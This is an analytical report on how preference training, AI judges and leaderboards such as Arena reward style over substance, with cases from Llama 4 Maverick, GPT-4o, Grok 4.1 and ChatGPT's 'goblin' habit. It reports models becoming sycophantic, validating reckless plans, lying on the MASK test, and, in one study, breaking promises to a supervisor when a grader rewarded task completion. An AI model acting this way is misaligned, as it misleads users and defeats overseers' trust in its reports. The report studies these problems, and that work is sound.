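It is unclear how much factual correctness fell, because the rating scale was based on the number of errors. An answer with five or more false claims got the lowest score regardless of its length, so a model that makes three times as many claims can lose points without getting a larger share of them wrong. For the same prompt, answers that scored higher on the content-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the scores had almost no relation to the error rate. More false claims can still harm a patient, but they aren't evidence that the model knows less medicine.

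The panel's overall preference also depends partly on its instructions. The researchers told it to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favored the original model's style. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and safety was unchanged. The evidence that the trained model became less concise is much stronger than the evidence that it became much worse overall.

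Researchers now commonly grade optimized models with a stronger AI judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers with both the training judge and a stronger one every 20 steps. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain why the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls, because a fixed bias would only shift a curve up or down. This is correct, but the effect of many style biases changes as the answers change. If the stronger judge gives long answers lower scores and training makes answers longer, its score can fall even when the substance of the answers hasn't changed.

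Narrowing also occurs within a rubric. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubrics into dimensions and found that scores on some dimensions fell systematically as the total rose. They attribute this partly to rubrics that have many more criteria for some dimensions than for others, a practical case of the wrong weights that Cross and colleagues analysed.

### Following the grader

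Training may also make a model more responsive to whatever it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents that described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as favoring different behavior. A late version broke a promise to a supervisor 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Later versions were also more likely to follow the grader's preference on neutral matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. These results come from one training run, and the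 trend was weaker on some tasks.

### Preference training can improve other qualities

None of this means that preference training makes models worse in general. Janiak and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from example answers, and trained it further on preferences about both helpfulness and safety. They compared five methods:

- PPO trains against a reward model.
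- Best-of-16 uses the same reward model to choose among 16 answers from the starting model.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from individual answers marked as desirable or undesirable.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines preference pairs with further imitation of the preferred answers.

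The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. The first test set resembles the training data, and the other two come from different sources.

| Method | Similar to training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
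| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The gains carried over to unfamiliar requests, and the models still refused no more than 2.2% of harmless ones. False refusals rose steeply when the researchers let PPO move the model further from its starting point, so they limited how far it could move.

Safety was part of the preference data, so these results don't contradict the theory of omitted dimensions. They show that a quality can improve a great deal when the score includes it, even if the score also covers helpfulness. The starting model had no comparable safety training, which left plenty of room for improvement.

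The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. All the methods performed about equally on factuality when the test questions resembled the training data, but DPO and KTO performed best on unfamiliar questions. However, for instruction-following tasks, the AI judge's definition of factuality included completeness, which can favor longer answers, and DPO and KTO often produced less concise answers than the starting model. The conciseness results are also uncertain, because human annotators agreed with the judge on conciseness only 63% of the time.

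## Which ranked and released models show these effects?

Several well-known models show one effect or the other, but there is little evidence of both together. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked high on Arena partly because of its style. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did well in tests with users but made the model too ready to agree with them. The causes are harder to establish than in training experiments, because companies change many things at once and publish few figures.

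### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o. But the model with that score wasn't the one people could download. Researchers noticed in the small print of Meta's documents that the company had entered an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

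Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. Arena's *Sentiment Control* found that the model also dropped when the regression included tone and emojis, as did Grok-3, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

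Arena also tested the version that Meta had released, and The Decoder reported that it ranked 32nd by 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* reported that it ranked below older rivals such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden custom versions. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the model's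 name.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also notes that he had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama. His remarks support the charge that Meta swapped models, but they don't show what made the experimental version popular.

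The fall from second place to fifth is the best available estimate of how much length and formatting contributed. The much larger gap between second and 32nd is between two different models, which may have differed in accuracy or in how well they followed instructions, as well as in style. Ranking both versions with style control on would be a fairer test. If the gap closed, style would be a good explanation for it.

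Ranks may also overstate the gap, because many models on Arena have nearly the same score. The released version did better on tests with known answers than on Arena. Epoch AI (*Llama 4 Maverick*) ranked it 15th of 101 models at release on an index that combines many benchmarks, although the two rankings don't cover the same models.

The Maverick case provides no evidence of narrowing. The released version scored 28.1% on a test of story comprehension at 120,000 tokens, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, but Meta had not tuned that version for Arena. To find out whether the tuning made the model worse at other tasks, researchers would have needed to run the experimental version on the same tests, and Meta hadn't released it.

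### Picking the best of 27 versions

Meta had tried many other versions on Arena before the launch. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles between January and March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on Arena's ranking for image understanding. A company could test its candidates privately and release the one that scored highest. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, with the Arena score as the target.

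Selection inflates the score even if the candidates are equally good. Suppose 27 models have the same true strength, and each measured score equals that strength plus a random, normally distributed error. A single score has about a 2.3% chance of landing two or more standard deviations above the truth. With 27 independent scores, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.977²⁷ ≈ 0.47.

On average, the highest of the 27 scores is about two standard deviations too high because of luck, so a company that publishes only that score reports an inflated result. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it would occur even if voters paid no attention to style.

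The number of points gained by picking the highest scorer from several models depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of each score is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equal models would gain about 20 points by chance.

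Arena's *Our Response* correctly notes that the two scores are within each other's margins of error, so they are not evidence of a real difference. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from random differences.

Arena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20. As Arena points out, such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes, a score's standard deviation is about 6 points for evenly matched models, and the highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, or about 14 points.

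The inflation from luck also shrinks gradually as new votes come in after the model's release. If a model has 2,000 votes from the private test and 2,000 new ones, all counted equally, about half of the inflation remains. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for models it had tested anonymously before release.

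In its first reply, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because a company can still test dozens of models and see their scores before choosing which to release. The rule stops companies from advertising the score of a model they never release, but they can still pick a model whose score was high by chance.

When the candidates differ, selection also finds the one voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not just chance. Arena considers such testing useful, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." Its argument is fair to the extent that votes reflect quality, but voters also reward length and tone, so testing more versions is partly a search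 for the style that wins the most votes.

Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's 27 models, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained or whether the winner differed in style from the rest. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on Arena. Singh and colleagues argue that only a few preferred companies knew they could test many versions. Arena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any company can test many versions, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

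### Training on questions from Arena

Companies with models on Arena also receive users' questions, which they can use in training. This helps more if the questions repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including close paraphrases.

To estimate the benefit of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. The other examples covered instruction following, mathematics, code and languages other than English. The researchers then measured each model's win rate on Arena-Hard against Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

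| Share of training data from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains on Arena don't carry over to other tasks, but one other test is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. Someone who practices programming questions may get much better at them without learning any more history or law.

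The evidence for narrowing is weak too. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.1 points with 30% Arena data but by only 0.6 points with 70%, so it didn't fall steadily as Arena data replaced other material. The experiment also can't show whether the answers got better or just matched a style that GPT-4o scores highly. That matters because an AI judge had already ranked a small, wordy Llama model above GPT-4 on the same benchmark.

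Arena objects that the experiment isn't evidence about Arena's own ranking, because Arena-Hard involves no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a high correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do well on one benchmark will rise equally on the other. Their result is good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-style questions, but much weaker evidence about how many places a company could gain on Arena.

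### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

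If that is right, shifting the balance between the reward's parts was enough to make the model worse, even without removing any of them. Cross and colleagues analyzed this problem of wrong weights.

Most of the tests before launch looked good. OpenAI used sets of questions to check mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, choices and usage with other users'. The group seemed to like the model. But an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings is a poor check on a model trained on thumbs-up ratings, because if users reward agreement, a more agreeable model scores higher in both training and the test.

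Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It trusted the good numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Early use and users' feedback made the problem clear to OpenAI within two days of the full release. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version.

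A shorter post from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Thumbs-up ratings plausibly have this weakness, because people can rate an answer as soon as they've read it but may not find out for weeks that the advice was bad.

Still, this is the company's early assessment, not an experiment. OpenAI did not publish sycophancy rates for the old and new versions, or results from a model trained without the new signal. User ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

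The update affected substance as well as style. Besides extra praise, the answers included assurances that reckless plans were sound, which better formatting or a cooler tone wouldn't fix. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good.

### Grok 4.1

A similar pattern appeared in November 2025 with xAI's Grok 4.1. Its training focused on style, personality and helpfulness, according to heise online's *Grok 4.1 aims to be more emotional, creative, and factually accurate*. For two weeks before the launch, xAI showed users unlabeled answers from the old and new models, and users preferred the new model's answers 64.78% of the time. Grok 4.1 also ranked first on Arena with a score of 1483, while Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

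xAI also published the less flattering numbers, in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which covers the model's safety tests. xAI measured deception with 1,000 questions from a dataset called MASK. A model counts as lying when it knowingly makes a false statement that it intends people to believe. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* and Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* reported the results below, where lower is better. The "thinking" version reasons before it answers.

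| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, thinking | Grok 4.1, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Sycophancy | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Sycophancy roughly tripled. Deception rose much less, and with 1,000 questions the non-thinking version's increase of 0.03 could be due to chance. But deception at least didn't fall, even though xAI had also trained Grok 4.1 to be honest, which it says reduces deception.

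This is better evidence of narrowing than OpenAI published about GPT-4o, because it includes numbers from before and after. But the two models differed in more than one way, so comparing them can't prove that training for a pleasing personality caused the change. It also doesn't show how much of Grok's rise on Arena came from style.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a particular reward. The habit began with GPT-5.1, and the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after that model's launch.

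ChatGPT then offered several optional personalities, including one called "Nerdy", which was playful and enthusiastic about science. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

During training, a reward signal scored how well answers fit this personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers with those words tended to get a higher reward. The developers had wanted playful language, and mentioning creatures was an easy way to produce it.

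The habit of mentioning creatures spread beyond the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only there. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks the model carried the habit over to other settings, and that training on its own answers then reinforced it. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later training, so a word that earns a high reward can end up in those examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

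OpenAI took months to find the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the investigation. The number of mentions didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to instruct it, in its coding tool, not to talk about goblins.

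This is the clearest case of a reward for surface style, because OpenAI identified the reward and compared answers to the same problems. It reported no loss of accuracy or safety. The case also shows that rewarding a style in one setting can change a model's answers in settings where the developers didn't intend the reward to apply.

### Arena's scores for agents

In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that uses signals from their behavior as well as people's preferences. Two of these signals turned out to measure how well an agent fixed its mistakes, but not how often it made them.

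The steerability score checked whether a model corrected an error right after a user pointed it out. A model that made more errors had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right earned none. The effect is easy to see in a simplified example, where the score is the share of corrections that lead to an immediate fix:

| In 100 tasks | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
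| Mistakes that the user corrects | 2 | 40 |
| Fixed right away | 1 | 36 |
| Score | 50% | 90% |
| Mistakes left after one correction | 1 | 4 |

The careless model gets the higher score, even though it interrupts the user twenty times as often and leaves more mistakes. On 30 September Arena changed the score to cover every turn it can judge, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time. Arena did this partly because the newest models needed fewer corrections, which the old score didn't reward. Repeated corrections still count more heavily than a single one.

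On 12 October Arena replaced a similar score, Bash Recovery. Bash is a program for running text commands on a computer. The score measured how many turns an agent took to recover after a command failed, so it left out sessions where nothing went wrong. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the failure. The new score, Bash Reliability, measures failures per command, and many models changed rank after the switch.

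Arena also changed how it detects failures. Its old rules sometimes treated a correct test or an empty search as a mistake, or missed errors in a chain of commands. An AI judge now checks each command's purpose and why it failed. This should be more accurate, but it makes the score depend on the judge. The new formula may also be flawed, since an agent could lower its failure rate by running many easy commands.

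Arena found these flaws in its own scores and doesn't report that any company exploited them. The flaws show how a score can omit an important quality, in this case getting things right the first time. They don't show that the score narrowed quality, because there is no evidence that it made models more careless.

### Which effect does each case show?

Only the goblin case traces a change in style to a specific reward. The other classifications are judgments about the more likely explanation.

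| Case | Effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Style inflation | The experimental version fell three places under style control, and no test shows whether it lost other qualities |
| Private testing of 27 versions | Neither | Choosing the highest score inflates it through luck, whatever the style |
| Training on Arena data | Neither, so far | The benchmark score rose, but knowledge showed no steady decline and the researchers didn't isolate style |
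| GPT-4o update | Probably both | Users liked a more flattering model that had become worse at challenging them |
| Grok 4.1 | Probably narrowing | Users preferred it, but sycophancy roughly tripled |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Style inflation | A reward for a playful personality favored answers with creature words |
| Arena's agent scores | Neither | The scores omitted a quality, but there is no evidence that models changed in response |

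## Can style be subtracted from a score?

Analysts can subtract style from a score, but only roughly. The most common correction estimates what the score would be if competing answers had the same length or formatting. This reduces the reward for padding, but it can also take away credit for good reasoning that needs space. Developers can still raise their scores through any style feature the correction leaves out.

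### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge favored long answers, so developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a correction with three steps:

1. The model and the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is the better one.
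2. A regression estimates how much of the judge's preference goes with the model itself, how much with the difference in length, and how much with the instruction.
3. The researchers set the length difference to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results. This average is the length-controlled win rate.

The regression is

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(s + φ·tanh(d) + ψ·γ),

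where the logistic function is the same one as in the Bradley-Terry model. The model's lead in strength over the baseline is s. The length difference, d, is measured in standard deviations, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others (γ), and for how much that matters to this model's chances (ψ).

Tanh levels off at 1, so extra length has less and less effect. A lead of one standard deviation in length counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995. Suppose a model has s = −0.5 and φ = 1, all instructions are equally hard, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its ordinary win rate is about 57%. Removing the length term lowers it to 38%.

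Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once, using all the models, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model to the ranking therefore doesn't change the old scores.

### How well did the correction work?

To test it, the researchers told models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be concise while keeping all the necessary information. The table shows each model's win rate under the two instructions.

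| Model | Ordinary: concise | Ordinary: detailed | Length-controlled: concise | Length-controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |

The correction removed most of the gap for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. But it only narrowed Claude 2.1's gap from 15 points to 12, and the older GPT-4's from 14 to 12. The remaining gaps could come from length bias that the correction missed, or the detailed answers could really have been better. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their length.

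The correction also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while several open models trained on preferences fell eight. One of those models wrote answers more than twice as long as GPT-4's. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

The length-corrected ranking agrees more closely with Chatbot Arena's human votes, which is the main evidence that it is better. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is uncertain (p = 0.07), and Arena's voters reward length too. The closer match therefore suggests that the AI judge had overvalued length compared with human voters, but it doesn't show that the corrected score measures substance.

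Reading a corrected score that way requires three assumptions, all open to objection: that style isn't part of quality, that the chosen features capture only style, and that a regression can separate their effect from the effect of substance.

### Should a ranking ignore style?

Headings help a reader find the relevant part of a long answer, and a numbered list makes instructions easier to follow. When Arena introduced a ranking that also checks facts in July 2026, it wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is essential in chat. It was more concerned that a stylish answer can hide errors, which it now tries to detect directly.

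Removing style from a comparison of models still makes sense because style is often easy to change. A developer who wants short, plain answers can ask for them, so a model's default length may matter little. Dubois and colleagues similarly argue that people usually want a benchmark to compare models, and that an instruction to be wordy shouldn't decide the result.

This defence holds even if style has value. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced Arena's style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* so that people could see the two effects separately. Which ranking is more useful depends on the reader. Someone who will use a chatbot as it comes has good reason to care about its default style, which the uncorrected ranking includes. A company that will write its own formatting instructions may learn more from the corrected ranking.

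But the corrected score is a prediction, and the model may not achieve it. A model that usually writes 600 words might leave out something important when a developer limits it to 200. The regression estimates how well the model's answers would score at another length without testing the model at that length.

### What length also measures

Length is easy to count, but it is not purely style. A proof needs its steps, and a comparison of five products needs more words than a comparison of two. Removing the effect of length from a score can therefore remove some of the effect of content.

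Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) provides a real case where this is hard to judge. The company ranked several Claude models in two versions, an ordinary one and one with extended "thinking" before the answer. Without style control, the two versions of Claude Opus 4 shared sixth place. These are their ranks under different controls:

| Control | Ordinary version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
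| None | 6 | 6 |
| Loading time | 7 | 9 |
| Length | 3 | 8 |
| Formatting | 5 | 5 |
| All three | 3 | 8 |

Scale AI attributes the thinking versions' drop to their slower responses. For this pair, however, controlling for length alone gives the same ranks as applying all three controls.

The correction was fair if the thinking version's extra words were padding, but it took away credit the model deserved if they came from more careful reasoning. Scale AI found that thinking versions beat ordinary ones on difficult prompts, which suggests that the extra thinking had some value. Difficult prompts were rare in its data, though, so this result doesn't show how much of the drop was fair.

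Loading time raises the same problem, because a slow response may reflect more work on the question.

### How a correction can penalize the better model

The third assumption is that the regression measures cause and effect. A regression can show that longer answers win more often among otherwise similar comparisons, but it can't show that length is the reason unless it accounts for everything else that affects both length and the vote. Li and colleagues warned that their analysis was observational and gave the example of step-by-step explanations, which can affect both.

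A hypothetical example shows how much damage this can do. Models A and B answer 100 equally difficult mathematics questions. On 60 of them, A includes a correct derivation, which makes its answer longer than B's. On the other 40, neither includes a derivation and the answers are equally long. Voters care about derivations and ignore length.

| Questions | A's answer | A wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
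| 60 | Longer, with a correct derivation | 48 | 80% |
| 40 | Same length, no derivation | 16 | 40% |
| All 100 | | 64 | 64% |

A is the better model by these votes, but only because of its derivations. An analyst might fit a regression with one term for A's strength and one for whether its answer is longer. The only evidence about answers of equal length comes from the 40 questions where A won 40% of the time, so the regression attributes the whole rise from 40% to 80% to length. With the length difference set to zero, it predicts that A would win 40% of all 100 comparisons, which makes A the loser.

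More data wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose the models answer another 40 questions, on which A writes long, padded answers and again wins 16 times. A's long answers have now won 64 of 100 comparisons, but its answers of equal length have still won 16 of 40, so the corrected win rate stays at 40%.

The analyst can fix this by adding a term for whether the answer contains a correct derivation. Padded answers won no more often than short ones, so the estimated effect of length drops to zero. A's predicted win rate at equal length is then 57%, which matches its actual record of 80 wins in 140 comparisons. But someone must check the derivations, the kind of work a simple vote was meant to avoid.

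The correction can also be too small. Some models may ramble when they don't know the answer. Their long answers then lose because they are wrong, which makes length look less attractive to voters than it is.

Arena's regression uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each. In Arena, two models with equally long answers therefore get the same deduction, even if one model's answers are long because of reasoning and the other's because of repetition.

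### Rewriting an answer without changing its claims

A stronger test is to change an answer's style while keeping its claims the same. A researcher lists the claims in an answer, rewrites the answer in a different style, and checks that no claim has been lost, changed or added. Voters or AI judges then compare the two versions in random order. If they consistently prefer one, its style should be the cause.

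It is hard to change one feature of an answer without changing others. Shortening an answer tends to remove examples and qualifications. Lengthening it without adding claims produces padding, so the test measures reactions to padding, which may differ from reactions to a naturally long answer. A language model asked to remove headings may also smooth the wording, correct a mistake or make the tone friendlier.

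In a restyling experiment by Zhou and colleagues, changing only the tone reversed about 2% of GPT-4o mini's correct safety verdicts, while a change that also added a possibly relevant claim reversed up to 20%. Anyone who treated the second change as purely stylistic would have greatly overestimated the effect of style. These figures apply to safety verdicts, so analysts can't use them to correct a preference ranking.

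Researchers can cancel out some of a rewriting program's habits by using it twice. They have the program rewrite a plain answer to add headings, then rewrite that version as plain text. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing either with the original, because the program wrote both. Researchers still have to check the claims, since the second rewrite can introduce new mistakes.

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because it can be changed without changing any words. A voting site could show the same answer with headings and bold text to a random half of its users and as plain text to the rest. In their 2024 post, Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomized trials on length and formatting. Arena's changelog, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, doesn't mention any.

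### How developers can get around a correction

Correcting a score for style changes which features developers can benefit from exploiting. If a ranking removes the average benefit of length, developers have less reason to make answers longer, but a cheerful tone or a few emojis can still win votes. Chen and colleagues added those two features to style control after newer models had begun to sound more expressive. The timing is consistent with developers shifting to uncorrected features, but it doesn't show that style control caused such a shift.

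There will always be more style features to control for. Arena's original style control, for example, omits varied vocabulary, which was associated with the largest gain in the French votes. Adding it could keep models from raising their scores through word choice alone, but because varied vocabulary may partly reflect substance, it could also remove more of the credit for good content.

Developers could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was only 3.7%, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that answers of normal length would do well.

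To fix this, they added a penalty for large length coefficients when fitting the regression, so that it attributes poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards. This reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the answers' win rate without any correction.

The researchers also compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-normalized method divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced method averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers.

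| Method | Points gained by cutting answers | Variation between concise and detailed prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| No correction | 0 | 26% | 0.94 |

None of the three methods is best on every test. The length-balanced method is the easiest to exploit because a few good long answers can determine half of the score. The length-controlled method is the least sensitive to wordiness, but shortening answers raises the score more under it than under the length-normalized method.

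Even if it captures the average effect of length accurately, a single coefficient penalizes extra length at the same rate in every answer, although voters may reward length more for some questions than for others. A developer could still raise a model's corrected score by adding length only where voters value it most.

### What Arena uses now

Arena left its search ranking uncorrected for style by default in August 2025, while it studied the problem, because style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat. It didn't say how the effects differed. One possibility is that links and quotations make search answers both longer and easier to check.

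This was a reasonable choice, since a correction that works for chat could make a search ranking worse. But leaving style in means the search ranking also rewards whatever style its voters like. Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can compare them. As of late October 2026, the changelog has no entry that reverses the default for search.

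Style control appears to be the default for Arena's main text ranking. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, labels the style-controlled version the "default view" in its October 2026 entries. Arena's own scores are consistent with this. On 18 November, Arena (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,526 points, close to its 1,527.5 in the style-controlled ranking of 28 October. Similar scores don't prove that the two rankings use the same method, but Arena also still mentions style control when explaining how it ranks models.

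Style control probably became the default on the text ranking before July 2025. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the changelog has recorded every change of method since that month, and it has no entry for this one. The August 2025 exception for search also makes more sense if style control was already the default.

LMArena has released its ranking code, including the part that handles style, and a sample of its votes, so anyone who doubts its choice of features can add or remove some and see which models change rank. A model that keeps its place under many reasonable choices probably doesn't rank there because of any feature tested. If its rank changes a lot, the votes alone can't show which ranking is right, and someone has to examine the answers.

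## Does scoring several qualities at once solve the problem?

Scoring several qualities at once solves only part of the problem. It helps protect the qualities a developer includes, if the measures are good and the weights are sensible. But when the developer combines the scores into one total, a gain on one quality can still make up for a loss on another, and every list of qualities leaves something out.

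### Arena's factuality ranking

Instead of correcting votes for style, the factuality ranking that Arena added in July 2026 looks for errors directly. Arena builds it from ordinary battles on its text and search rankings:

1. It picks battles at random and splits each answer into separate claims.
2. It keeps the claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. A statement of the US president's age qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance doesn't.
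3. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates the estimates using claims whose truth is already established.
4. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

The result for answer A is

logistic((average for A − average for B) / T),

where 0.5 is a tie and a value near 1 is a clear win. Arena sets the constant T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. It then finds the Bradley-Terry strengths that minimize

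(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the factuality results),

plus a small penalty that keeps the strengths from becoming extreme. The misfit is large when the strengths make the observed results improbable. With w at 0 only votes count, and with w at 1 only facts do. Arena uses a weight of 25%, and users have to switch the factuality ranking on.

Some answers, such as poems, make no checkable claims. Arena handles them as follows:

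| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | The higher average wins |
| Only one, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false on the whole | The answer without claims wins |
| Neither | None, so only the human vote counts |

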